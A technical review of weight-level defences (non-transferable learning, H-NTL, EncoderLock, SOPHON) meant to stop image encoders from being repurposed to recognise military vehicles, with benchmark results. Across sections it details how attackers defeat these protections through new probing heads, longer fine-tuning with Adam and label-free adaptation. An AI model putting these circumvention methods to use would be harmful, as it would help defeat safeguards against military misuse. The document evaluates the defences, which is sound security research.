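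In all these tests the user runs the finished classifier, head included, on restricted pictures and accepts its answers. This user is a weaker attacker than someone who probes or fine-tunes an encoder. Wang and colleagues also tested six methods a thief might use to remove the ownership mark, several of which retrained the model on 30% of the training set. Accuracy on patterned pictures never rose above 16.3%. But *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), reports that later work removed the restriction with less than a tenth of the authorised data.

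Two successors changed what the model learns to rely on. CUTI-domain (2023) drops the distance term and makes recognition depend on the visual style peculiar to the authorised domain, so the model fails on pictures without that style. *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces H-NTL, which uses a second network to separate each picture's content from its style. H-NTL then trains the model's features to follow content on authorised pictures and style alone on restricted ones.

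The example behind H-NTL is a wildlife park that wants to stop a zoo from using its classifier for camels and sheep. A method that relies only on statistics may learn to recognise desert and grassland instead of the animals, because wild camels are usually in desert and wild sheep on grassland. The classifier would then fail at the zoo as intended, but it would also fail on a wild camel standing on grass.

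### Shared labels

Hong, Xiang and Liu list 11 methods in this family, and nine of them assume that the authorised and restricted domains share their labels, as the park and the zoo share the same animals and all five digit sets share the same ten digits. The defender must then train a model to recognise a 7 in one style and misclassify it in another. Because the style identifies the domain, the model has an easy cue for when to fail.

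Going from everyday photographs to military vehicles is a much bigger jump. The labels are different, but the style may be the same. A tank and a tractor photographed in the same field on the same afternoon share the light, the background and the camera, and differ in what H-NTL would call content. A defence that makes the encoder fail on a foreign style has little style difference to exploit here.

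The loss is also hard to apply, because E_restr is the error of the model's own head on restricted pictures, and a head trained on everyday objects has no output for a howitzer. The defender could add a second head for military vehicles and train the encoder to make that head fail, but the attacker would train a different head.

### Why a new head can get through

Ding and colleagues argue that non-transferable learning does not protect an encoder from probing, because an encoder comes without a fixed head. Neither factor in the loss directly prevents a new head from working.

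MMD does not use class labels, so it can increase without making the classes harder to separate. Suppose an encoder has a single feature, which is near 0 for tanks and near 1 for howitzers, and a head separates them at 0.5. If training then adds 10 to the feature of every military picture, MMD increases because the military pictures no longer resemble the authorised ones, and the old head classifies them all as howitzers. But the tanks are now near 10 and the howitzers near 11, so a new head that separates them at 10.5 is as accurate as the old one was before the shift. The same is true with thousands of features, because shifting all the military pictures by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them.

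E_restr does use the labels, but it measures only the error of one head. A model that labelled every 3 as a 4, every 4 as a 5, and so on would get every image wrong, but its answers would still reveal the digit.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to rule this out, but it does not cover someone who trains a new head directly on the features. The theorem states that raising the error lowers the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much the features reveal about the right answer. Its proof assumes that the features are informative about the label only through the model's prediction. But the prediction is computed from the features and can discard information they still contain.

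Ding and colleagues saw this when they plotted the features of a model with MNIST-M as the authorised domain and USPS as the restricted one. The two domains had moved apart, but USPS digits of the same class still clustered together. A new head classified 77.3% of them correctly, compared with 94.7% on the unmodified encoder. The clusters were even clearer with CUTI-domain, which has no distance term.

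A new head does not always restore accuracy on the restricted domain. When Ding and colleagues swapped the two datasets, it scored only 12.8%. MMD also rises when the restricted domain's features cluster more tightly, and if training squeezes them almost to a point, the differences between classes disappear. That may have happened here, but the loss does not require it, since moving the cluster away from the permitted domain's features also raises MMD.

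Hong, Xiang and Liu also found that retraining only the last layer on restricted pictures left the accuracy of all three methods near chance. That layer probably takes its input from other layers of the original head, which were also trained to fail and may already have discarded the information that distinguished the classes. Ding and colleagues replaced the whole head, which is closer to what someone who had only the encoder would do. A provider would have to train new heads on restricted pictures to learn which of these outcomes applies to its own encoder, and the original experiments did not include this test.

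## EncoderLock: keeping a hosted encoder from recognising military vehicles

Training a new head can undo much of what non-transferable learning does, so Ding and colleagues built EncoderLock, a defence that trains against new heads from the start. The method, described in *Probe-Me-Not*, changes a small number of an encoder's weights so that its features no longer separate restricted pictures into classes, whichever head someone trains on them. Its main test used pictures of military vehicles, so it is the closest match to the running example.

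The attacker is either a customer of a hosted encoder, such as the one Clarifai sells, or someone with a sealed copy. Either way, the attacker sees only the encoder's output features but can train any head on them. In the main tests, the attacker has a tenth of the training data from the restricted domain. Ding and colleagues exclude attackers who copy the encoder by training a second network on its outputs.

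### Which weights to change

Large networks have more weights than they need, and different weights matter for different kinds of picture. EncoderLock looks for weights that matter a lot for restricted pictures and little for authorised ones. The provider runs a batch of each kind through the encoder and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how fast the error changes as that weight changes. Each weight then gets a score:

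score = |gradient on restricted pictures / gradient on authorised pictures|

A weight with gradients of 0.02 for military pictures and 0.001 for authorised ones scores 20, while a weight with gradients of 0.5 for both scores only 1. The second weight matters more for military pictures, but changing it would harm performance on authorised pictures just as much, so EncoderLock does not change it. But a weight that hardly matters for either kind of picture can still score highly, since gradients of 0.0001 and 0.000001 give a score of 100.

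In the version for labelled data, each round adds the 100 highest-scoring weights to the set that training may change, for at most 100 rounds. Training can therefore change at most 10,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the 11.4 million in ResNet-18, the small image network used in the main military test. Changing so few weights should preserve most of the encoder's performance on other tasks.

### The loss and the opposing head

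Training then adjusts the selected weights to lower this loss:

L = E_auth + ln(1 + α · E_auth / E_restr), with α = 1,000.

E_auth and E_restr are again the errors on authorised and restricted pictures, each measured through a head. Wang and colleagues subtracted a term for the restricted error and had to cap it. Here the second term shrinks towards zero as the restricted error grows but never becomes negative, so the loss needs no cap.

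Because α is so large, the 1 inside the logarithm usually matters little, and the second term is close to ln α + ln E_auth − ln E_restr. Doubling the restricted error therefore lowers the loss by about 0.69, whether the error goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 2 to 4. Doubling the authorised error raises the loss by at least that much. This keeps training stable when one error is far larger than the other, which Ding and colleagues found to be a problem with the earlier losses.

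If the error is 0.1 on authorised pictures and 0.5 on restricted ones, the loss is 5.40. If training raises the restricted error to 2.3, the error from guessing evenly among ten classes, the loss falls to 3.90. If the authorised error also doubles to 0.2, the loss falls only to 4.68, about half the improvement.

E_restr still depends on the head, and an encoder that makes one head inaccurate may not do the same to another. So after each update the provider creates a new head with random weights, trains it on labelled restricted pictures and measures its accuracy on others. If the head is still too accurate, the encoder trains against it in another round. The process stops when a new head's accuracy falls below a chosen level or the rounds run out. The encoder's weights minimise L while the restricted head's weights maximise it, since a head that learns well lowers E_restr and so raises L.

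This addresses the gap in non-transferable learning, because a uniform shift of the features or a swap of labels would reduce only the current head's accuracy. To keep accuracy low for newly trained heads, the encoder has to make its features for different vehicles harder to tell apart.

EncoderLock takes little computing time. A round with ResNet-18 and military images took just under two minutes on one graphics card, and Ding and colleagues put the whole defence at 0.1 to 6 hours, depending on the encoder and the data.

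### Without labels

A provider may have pictures of military vehicles but nobody to label them. The version for unlabelled data replaces both errors with a contrastive loss, which comes from self-supervised training. The provider makes an altered copy of each picture by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. For each picture, the loss is

−ln(similarity to its own altered copy / sum of its similarities to all the altered copies in the batch).

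In a batch of four, if a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to each of the other three pictures, the fraction is 0.9/1.2 and the loss is 0.29. If all four similarities are equal, the fraction is a quarter and the loss is 1.39. The features then do not distinguish one photograph from another, so they cannot distinguish a tank from a howitzer. Training lowers this loss on authorised pictures and raises it on restricted ones, using the same log-ratio formula as before.

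Ding and colleagues' digit tests count against their claim that this version holds against any head. They argue that it does, and so needs no opposing head, because it acts on the features directly. With SVHN house numbers authorised and SYN-D's computer-generated digits restricted, a new head still classified 94.01% of the restricted digits correctly, down from 96.96%. The labelled version had cut this to 15.66%. Plots of the features for another pair of digit sets still showed small clusters of the same digit, which a head can learn from.

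### From a description

If a provider has no restricted pictures, only a phrase such as "military vehicles", EncoderLock generates the pictures. The language model GPT-4 writes ten short prompts on the theme, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produces 1,000 images from them. The unlabelled version of EncoderLock then uses these images as the restricted domain.

A separate vision encoder computes features for the generated pictures and scores how similar the pictures from each pair of prompts are. GPT-4 uses these scores to rewrite prompts whose pictures are too much alike. In an example from Ding and colleagues, "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" had a similarity of 0.3 because both produced a gun barrel. GPT-4 changed them to "artillery system" and "combat vehicles", and the similarity fell to 0.02. This repeats until every pair has a low score or the scores stop falling.

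### The military test

The main test used ImageNette as the authorised domain, which has ten easily distinguished classes, including a spaniel and a garbage truck. The restricted domain was a public collection of military vehicle photographs with broad classes such as tanks and armoured combat support vehicles. Ding and colleagues probed ResNet-18 on both domains before and after applying each version of EncoderLock, and ran the tests five times.

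| What the provider had | Accuracy on authorised pictures | Accuracy on military vehicles | Relative drop on military vehicles | Performance Protection Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 96.59% | 60.55% | – | – |
| Labelled pictures | 94.17% | 11.48% | 81% | 5.1 |
| Unlabelled pictures | 93.43% | 18.34% | 70% | 3.2 |
| A description, refined prompts | 92.86% | 23.69% | 61% | 2.5 |
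| A description, GPT-4's first prompts | Above 92.86% | 38.61% | 36% | 1.5–1.6 |
| A description, hand-written prompts | Above 92.86% | 41.81% | 31% | 1.4 |

With labelled pictures, EncoderLock held the attacker's accuracy to 11.48%, which is hardly better than guessing if the military set has about ten equally common classes, as most of the paper's other sets do. Under the same assumption, the encoder with refined prompts still left the attacker more than twice as accurate as guessing.

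The index in the last column is Ding and colleagues' way of weighing protection against damage. With A₀ and A₁ again standing for probing accuracy before and after the change,

Performance Protection Index = (A₀/A₁ on the restricted domain) / (A₀/A₁ on the authorised domain).

For the labelled version, the index is (60.55/11.48) / (96.59/94.17) = 5.27/1.026, or about 5.1. For refined prompts, it is (60.55/23.69) / (96.59/92.86) = 2.56/1.040, or about 2.5. An index of 1 means that both domains lost the same proportion of their accuracy. An admissible domain can replace the authorised one in the formula.

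With MNIST-M digits authorised and USPS digits restricted, labelled EncoderLock has an index of 5.3, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 for two older methods, non-transferable learning and CUTI-domain. CUTI-domain damaged the authorised digits more than the restricted ones. When the two sets are swapped, non-transferable learning has a slightly higher index than EncoderLock, 4.7 to 4.1.

The index is a poor guide to whether an encoder is worth releasing, though. An encoder that scored 11.48% on military vehicles and only 48.3% on authorised pictures would be useless, yet its index of 2.6 would be higher than the refined-prompt version's 2.5. The index also depends on the starting score. With ten equal classes, reducing accuracy to chance gives a ratio of at most 6.1 if it starts at 60.55%, but 9 if it starts at 90%. The two accuracies together are more informative than the index.

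A provider cannot safely weaken the defence by applying only some of the weight changes. When Ding and colleagues applied a random half of the selected changes, accuracy on authorised and admissible images was worse than with all of them. The changed weights seem to depend on one another, so applying only some of the changes damages the encoder in ways that training would otherwise have repaired.

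### Why vaguer prompts worked better

The refined prompts brought accuracy on military images down to 23.69%, against 41.81% for the hand-written prompts, although the hand-written ones look like the better description. The hand-written list names ten kinds of ground vehicle, including tanks, self-propelled artillery and armoured personnel carriers, which is close to what the test pictures show. The refined list includes a nuclear-powered deep-sea explorer, a stealth surveillance plane and a missile defence network.

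Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to the refined prompts' broader coverage of the theme. That fits the unlabelled loss, which erases differences between pictures and has few to erase in a batch of near-identical armoured vehicles. The breadth also had a drawback, because this version did the most harm to authorised pictures. It strongly affected green areas in those pictures, which they link to camouflage. The comparison uses only one list of each kind, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

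Picture quality mattered as much as prompt wording. Stable Diffusion builds an image in steps, and using five steps instead of 50 raised accuracy on military images from 23.69% to 46.25%. Adding heavy noise to good pictures had almost the same effect. Better pictures take longer to generate, but even at the slowest setting, 0.8 pictures a second, the full set of 1,000 took only about 20 minutes.

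Using a better image generator does not solve the problem of vehicles that were rare in its training data. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO (2026) used FLUX, a much newer model than the one Ding and colleagues used, in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. They report that such models can draw a generic armed reconnaissance vehicle but lack information about particular types. They had to train FLUX further on 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle to get a recognisable Boxer or Fennek.

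EncoderLock's military test used broad classes, for which generic pictures may be good enough. Telling a Leopard tank from an Abrams requires finer features, which pictures of a generic tank may do little to disrupt. A provider with as few as eight photographs of each vehicle could follow Fokkinga and colleagues and generate better data for the restricted domain, but it would no longer be working from a description alone.

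### Meta's DINO encoder

ResNet-18 is small and old, so Ding and colleagues repeated the test on a vision transformer from DINO, the first generation of the family that led to DINOv3. Meta trained it without labels on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. ImageNette was again the authorised dataset. After locking, accuracy on military vehicles was 21.56% with the labelled version, 18.15% with the unlabelled version and 29.26% with the description-based version.

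The first two rank in the opposite order to the ResNet-18 result. The labelled version was still the more precise of the two because it reduced accuracy on authorised pictures less. But even when the provider had labels, a fifth of the military pictures were classified correctly, a weaker result than the 11.48% on ResNet-18.

The labelled version gave uneven results on other restricted sets. The table covers the same DINO encoder with ImageNette as the authorised set, on which the original encoder scored 87.26%.

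| Restricted set | Restricted accuracy before | Restricted accuracy after | Authorised accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, small photographs in ten classes | 73.50% | 10.53% | 86.80% |
| CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten classes | 74.99% | 36.70% | 86.83% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny photographs in 100 classes | 53.31% | 12.07% | 82.62% |
| MNIST digits | 92.06% | 47.56% | 85.20% |

Accuracy on STL-10 fell to chance with almost no loss on the permitted task, but nearly half of the MNIST digits were still classified correctly. The original score of 87.26% looks low for an encoder whose training data contains the same ten ImageNette classes, so the heads in these tests may have extracted less from the features than a more careful attacker would.

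### What else the encoder lost

After blocking military vehicles, Ding and colleagues tested three admissible domains: video-game weapons, with 11 classes such as the AK-47; ordinary vehicles, including sedans and buses; and animals, such as chickens and butterflies. All five versions reduced performance most on the weapons. Performance on ordinary vehicles fell only slightly, much as it did on animals, even though a bus has more in common with an armoured carrier than a rifle does.

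A possible explanation comes from Ding and colleagues' heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that contribute most to a classifier's answer. On a picture of a tank, the original encoder's heat map covered the main gun. After the labelled defence, it covered the track instead, and the head labelled the tank an armoured combat support vehicle. If EncoderLock removed what the encoder had learned about gun barrels, accuracy would fall on pictures of rifles but not on pictures of buses. A few heat maps are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the accuracy results.

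A haulage firm that sorts pictures of lorries might hardly notice EncoderLock, and a building firm that counts excavators could be fine too, since the encoder still recognised tracks. A website that uses the encoder to find guns in users' photographs would be worse off, although its purpose is harmless and nobody meant to block it.

The digit tests show how severe this can be when domains are similar. With SVHN house numbers authorised and USPS digits restricted, the labelled version cut accuracy on MNIST from 95.3% to 12.0%, although MNIST was an admissible domain, not the restricted one. With SVHN still authorised but MNIST-M restricted instead, accuracy on MNIST fell to 17.3%, while accuracy on USPS stayed at 93.1%. A provider could hardly have predicted which similar dataset would stay usable, so it would have to test every use it cared about.

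### Where "military" imagery begins

EncoderLock requires the provider to define the restricted domain in advance, which Ding and colleagues list as a limitation. This is easy for digits, but which vehicles count as military depends on who defines the category.

Janes' *Military Ground Vehicle*, a set of market definitions from the defence intelligence company, includes ambulances, large trucks and fire engines at military airfields. It also includes any commercial vehicle that a military organisation uses, such as an ordinary pickup. It excludes unmanned vehicles and towed artillery, so GPT-4's antique cannon is not a military vehicle under this definition.

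One commonly used kind of dataset separates military from civilian vehicles by appearance. Singal and Rao (2021), in *Military and Civilian Vehicles Classification*, collected 6,772 images and labelled the vehicles as military trucks, tanks, aircraft and helicopters, or as civilian cars and aircraft, with no class for civilian trucks. A provider that used the military images as the restricted domain and the civilian images as the authorised one could end up blocking trucks in general, because the data includes no civilian trucks for comparison.

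An encoder processes only the image, and an unmarked army pickup looks the same as a farmer's. Unlike a licence, a weight-level defence therefore has to rely on visible signs that often accompany military use, such as guns, armour or camouflage. Heat maps suggest that EncoderLock relies on guns, a cue that came from the training data and that nobody chose deliberately. In the description-only version, GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion define the category, and their first list for "military vehicles" included a cyberpunk hoverbike.

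"Recognising" is ambiguous in a second way. Heads in the military test had to name the type of military vehicle, but none had to decide whether a vehicle was military, which might be enough for a surveillance system. The unlabelled version makes the encoder's representations of military pictures more alike, but nothing in its loss keeps them close to civilian ones. A locked encoder could therefore separate military from civilian vehicles as well as the original does, or better. The experiments do not test this.

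### How well the result holds up

Ding and colleagues tested their defence against a wider variety of attacks than most researchers do. They trained 16 different heads on one locked encoder, with one to four layers and up to 136 million parameters. MNIST was the authorised dataset and USPS the restricted one. Every head scored above 99% on MNIST, and none scored above 17.89% on USPS.

Twelve of the 16 heads had exactly that score, which matches the share of zeros in the standard USPS test set (359 of 2,007 digits, or 17.89%). The other scores (13.15%, 9.87% and 8.47%) match the shares of ones, twos and sixes. So each head probably gave a single digit as its answer to every picture. That would happen if the features held no usable information or if the heads' training had stalled at the start, so the agreement between the 16 heads is weaker evidence than it looks.

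When Ding and colleagues increased the attacker's share of the restricted training data from 10% to 100%, the attacker's accuracy rose slightly but stayed low. On three pairs of digit sets, a new head on the locked encoder did worse than a network trained from scratch.

The paper calls an encoder secure if it meets that condition and also keeps the loss on the authorised domain below 2%. The digit encoders were well within this limit, with losses of 0.25% or less. All three main versions in the ResNet-18 military test exceeded it, with relative drops of 2.5%, 3.3% and 3.9%. The excess is small, but it means that the paper's strongest security claim applies to digits and not to military vehicles. The checks with different heads and the comparison with training from scratch also used only digits.

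The low starting score is a bigger concern, because an encoder that classifies only 60.55% of military vehicles correctly is not much of a threat. The probe that van Woerden and colleagues trained reached 84.0% on 18 specific types, a harder task than classifying broad categories. The test sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but ResNet-18 is clearly weak by current standards. An encoder that performs as well as DINOv3 did in the traffic tests by Delazeri and colleagues probably represents a tank in many overlapping ways, through its hull, wheels, turret and surroundings, so removing one may leave enough of the others to recognise it. A budget of 10,000 weights would also cover only about one in 700,000 of the weights in a model of DINOv3's size.

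The authorised domain was also narrow. Of the ten classes EncoderLock had to preserve, perhaps only the garbage truck looks anything like a tank. The maker of a general encoder wants to preserve nearly everything, including lorries, tractors and cranes. Ding and colleagues found that their method works less well when the authorised and prohibited domains are alike. With MNIST authorised, accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs fell to 1.19%, about chance, but accuracy on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that includes letters, fell only to 32.04%. Blocking military vehicles while preserving a general encoder's other abilities would be much more like the EMNIST case.

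Classification is also only part of what a military user needs. Liezenga and colleagues worked with video in which vehicles were often small or partly hidden by trees, and every detector they tried struggled with small objects seen from the air. EncoderLock might do little to hinder a program that, like theirs, only has to detect vehicles, not classify them, because it reduced accuracy on ordinary vehicles only slightly in tests. Ding and colleagues left other tasks, such as outlining objects, for future work.

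Military researchers who build detectors also tend to go beyond probing. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector built on DINOv2, including the encoder's own weights, to detect 15 types of vehicle, using as few as eight real pictures per type. Ding and colleagues do not claim that EncoderLock stops someone who can do this. It changes a tiny fraction of the encoder's weights, and they did not test whether further training would reverse those changes. SOPHON is designed to defend against this kind of fine-tuning.

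So the method fits best where the encoder stays on a server, because customers can't retrain it there and the provider can add other controls, such as screening what customers send. But the lock only hinders customers who don't have an equally good encoder of their own. Anyone can still download the original DINO model used in the case study and probe it for military vehicles. EncoderLock would hinder an attacker much only if the provider's encoder were considerably better than the free ones and the provider had kept every unlocked copy to itself.

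## SOPHON: training against simulated fine-tuning, and a later benchmark of it

Anyone who downloads an encoder can keep training it, so a defence built into its weights has to survive changes to them. Deng and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, designed SOPHON for this purpose. They named it after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technological progress on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

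Their goal is that fine-tuning the protected model on the restricted task should cost at least as much as training from scratch. The provider cannot know how the attacker will train, but can rehearse the attack before release. If θ stands for the released weights and φ(θ) for the weights after someone has fine-tuned them, the provider looks for the θ that minimises

μ · E_auth(θ) − average of E_restr(φ(θ)).

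E_auth and E_restr are the errors on authorised and restricted images, the average is over many ways of fine-tuning, and μ sets the weight of authorised performance. The restricted error here is that of the model after a fine-tuning attack, whereas non-transferable learning uses the error of the model as released.

### Rehearsing the attack

No formula gives φ(θ), because fine-tuning is a long series of small steps, so SOPHON carries out the steps. It alternates between two loops.

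The suppression loop copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on restricted images for 50 steps, as an attacker would. After each step, it measures how well the copy performs on other restricted images. It then adds up the 50 measurements and changes the original model's weights so that the same attack would be less effective. The second loop trains the model normally on authorised images to repair any damage from the suppression loop.

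Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the error 50 steps later would require second derivatives and a lot of computation. SOPHON instead uses an approximation from meta-learning, a field that normally looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. It computes the gradient at the copy's weights and uses it to update the original's weights. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the method less accurate.

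The rehearsals vary so that the defence does not depend on one kind of attacker. Each rehearsal draws a learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, from five values between 0.000001 and 0.01, and a batch size from five values between 50 and 250 pictures. It starts either from the whole model or from the model with a new last layer. The rehearsed attacker always updates every weight and uses Adam, a popular optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights). By default, three rehearsals come before each repair step and the cycle repeats 800 times, for a total of about 120,000 rehearsed steps.

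SOPHON tries to leave the model with parameters where its error in the restricted domain is high and any small change would raise it further. Other parameters would give a lower error, but an attacker who fine-tunes in small steps that reduce the error would not reach them.

### Losses that settle

Trying to make the copy fail by maximizing its ordinary error, called cross-entropy, makes training unstable. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right label. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the error with respect to the right class's score has size 1 − p.

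In normal training, the push on the score conveniently fades as p approaches 1. When the goal is to raise the error, the push grows as p falls, from 0.1 when p is 90% to 0.99 when p is 1%, so training pushes hardest on a model that is already failing. Deng and colleagues show five failed runs, in which the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number. Wang and colleagues had capped the restricted error in non-transferable learning, and Ding and colleagues had put it inside a logarithm. Deng and colleagues replaced the restricted error with losses that training can minimise.

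One of them, inverse cross-entropy, is

−ln(1 − p).

The loss's gradient with respect to the right class's score has size p. As p falls from 90% to 1%, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.01 and the gradient from 0.9 to 0.01, so training settles once the model has stopped giving the right answer.

The alternative measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, meaning that every class gets the same probability. For C classes with probabilities p₁ to p_C, it is

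−(1/C) · [ln(C · p₁) + … + ln(C · p_C)].

With ten classes, a model that gives one class 91% and each of the others 1% has a loss of 1.85, while a model that gives each class 10% has a loss of zero. The gradient with respect to a class's score is that class's probability minus 1/C, so it again reaches zero when all classes are equally likely. Deng and colleagues used these two losses more than 200 times and saw no unstable runs.

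Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled pictures and targets only the task that the labels describe. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider who wants to stop a model from guessing people's race from their faces, but not their gender. The other loss, the distance from uniform predictions, needs no labels, and they expect it to suppress every classification of the restricted pictures. If a provider used inverse cross-entropy to suppress the naming of military vehicle types, the protection might be weaker against an attacker who wanted to sort damaged tanks from intact ones. The experiments compare the stability of the two losses but do not test how selective they are.

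### The original experiments

Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, a network of 53.9 million parameters that combines convolution with a transformer's attention, on the ten classes of ImageNette. They then restricted its transfer to five other ten-class datasets, one at a time. The defender and the attacker each got half of the training pictures from the restricted dataset. The attacker fine-tuned for 20 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, which took about 5,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over five runs. CINIC is an enlarged version of CIFAR-10.

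| Restricted set | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning the original model | Fine-tuning the SOPHON model | SOPHON model on ImageNette (original: 99.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 96.2% |
| CINIC | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

For comparison, a model protected by non-transferable learning reached 84.4% on CIFAR-10 after the same fine-tuning, about the same as an unprotected one.

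In all five runs, accuracy on SVHN was 19.6%, which is exactly the share of ones in the test set. On MNIST, accuracy was 11.3% for most of the training, again matching the share of ones. The fine-tuned networks were apparently giving the same answer to every picture. This is consistent with a model stuck in a local optimum, but it shows only that the attacker's training had stalled. The network may still have held information that a different kind of training could use.

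Other runs also suggest that some information survives the protection. When Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the protected model sometimes scored about 1% on CIFAR-10, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network can hardly be wrong so consistently unless its output still depends on the image. The protected model never ended above 10% at any of the five batch sizes, or at any learning rate except the highest, where results varied widely between runs for both protected and unprotected models.

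The defence also worked on four smaller networks, three ResNets and a VGG, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted set. They scored between 11.9% and 18.0% after fine-tuning, and the VGG, the smallest, did worst. All five networks lost between 3.4 and 4.2 points of authorised accuracy. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger networks can satisfy both aims more easily. But with ResNet-18, pre-training gave no advantage for the defence to remove, because fine-tuning the original model gave 71.5% and training from scratch gave 72.1%.

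They also tried probing the frozen SOPHON model with a new last layer, which scored 10.4% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. But the same attack on the original model reached only 44.5% and was still improving when training stopped. Features from a network trained on about 13,000 pictures of ten classes are of little use to a probe, whereas DINOv3's frozen features are often good enough without fine-tuning. The test is therefore weak evidence that SOPHON would stop someone from probing a strong encoder.

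For image generators, Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise, to predict all zeros on restricted pictures. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on celebrity faces, the protected generator's error was 0.705 and still falling, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

### When the attacker keeps going

The attacker in most of these experiments used the Momentum optimiser. Deng and colleagues also tested four others on CIFAR-10, and extended the fine-tuning to 50 epochs for three of them because accuracy had begun to rise.

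| Optimiser | Training from scratch, 20 epochs | Fine-tuning the original, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 10 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

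With Adam and Adadelta, the attacker did much better than by training from scratch, but worse than with the original model. Deng and colleagues call such a result a partial success for the attacker. Results with Adagrad varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the attacker must have recovered performance in some runs but not in others.

The result for Adam is the most informative because SOPHON had simulated fine-tuning with Adam during training, yet longer fine-tuning with Adam still overcame the defence. The simulation covered 50 steps, and the defence held for about 2,500 real steps before accuracy began to climb. That is impressive for such a short simulation, but fine-tuning for more than 2,500 steps is ordinary practice.

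Deng and colleagues estimate that the defence multiplies the attacker's effort by ten, since fine-tuning took 40 to 50 epochs, compared with the three or four that training from scratch needed to level off. This is still a small amount of computation. Fifty epochs come to about 12,500 steps on 64-by-64-pixel images, about a tenth of the number the provider spent on rehearsals. The extra work may discourage a hobbyist, but it would hardly hinder a company with a few graphics cards.

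The attacker in these runs also had tens of thousands of labelled pictures, while the one in the running example has a few hundred. Scarce data might help SOPHON, because a network trained for thousands of steps on a few hundred pictures can memorise them. The original experiments did not test a set that small.

### NTLBench

A year after SOPHON, Hong and colleagues included it in NTLBench, the first benchmark to test this family of defences under the same conditions. It covers five methods: the original non-transferable learning, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL (work Hong had also led) and SOPHON.

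The benchmark has 15 attacks. In five, the attacker has only authorised images and retrains on them to try to restore the blocked ability. In four, the attacker fine-tunes on labelled restricted images, as in SOPHON's own tests. In the other six, the attacker has restricted images without labels and adapts the classifier using the classifier's own predictions.

Hong and colleagues measured pre-attack performance on nine groups of datasets, but they report attack results only for CIFAR and STL. Both contain small photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles, and one served as the authorised domain and the other as the restricted one. The researchers trained a VGG-13 network for at most 50 epochs, then gave the attacker a tenth of the training set and up to 50 epochs. The last three columns give accuracy on the restricted domain after the most successful attack of each kind.

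| Method | Authorised accuracy, no attack | Restricted accuracy, no attack | Authorised pictures only | Labelled restricted pictures | Unlabelled restricted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2% | 65.7% | – | – | – |
| Non-transferable learning | 83.9% | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
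| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

SOPHON did worst against labelled fine-tuning, the one attack it was built to resist. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the restricted domain from 24.8% to 72.9%, above the 65.7% of an ordinary model without fine-tuning. SOPHON also reduced accuracy on the authorised domain the most, to almost 19 points below that of ordinary training.

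CUTI-domain's much better figure in the same column, 15.9%, understates what an attacker with labelled pictures can achieve. Such an attacker can get at least 63.8%, the result when CUTI-domain was adapted without using labels, because they can simply ignore the labels they have.

The low scores under labelled fine-tuning may reflect failed training more than a strong defence. In one test of CUTI-domain, accuracy ended at 8.8% on the restricted pictures and 10.1% on the authorised ones, so the network had stopped working altogether. A serious attacker would notice this and start again with other settings. Non-transferable learning shows a similar pattern, with 17.6% on restricted pictures and 13.9% on authorised ones. SOPHON's network still scored 68.0% on authorised pictures after the attack that harmed it most, down from 69.5%, so it could still learn.

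Attacks that use no labels may matter less for military imagery. They worked here because both collections use the same set of labels, but an attacker who wants to identify howitzers with an encoder trained on everyday photographs has to obtain labels for them.

### Whether the benchmark is fair to SOPHON

NTLBench probably tested a poorly trained version of SOPHON. In the original experiments, the protected models scored close to chance on restricted pictures before fine-tuning. In the benchmark, SOPHON started at 24.8%, so the suppression had not fully worked even before the attack. The repair loop also seems to have left accuracy on authorised pictures well below what the network could reach, since it rose from 69.5% to 83.4% when Hong and colleagues trained the finished model a little more on a tenth of those pictures.

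The training budget is a likely cause. Hong and colleagues describe SOPHON as needing an extremely high number of epochs, and the benchmark allowed 50. They tuned each method by trying five values around its original settings and keeping the one that performed best on separate validation images, but this could not substitute for more epochs.

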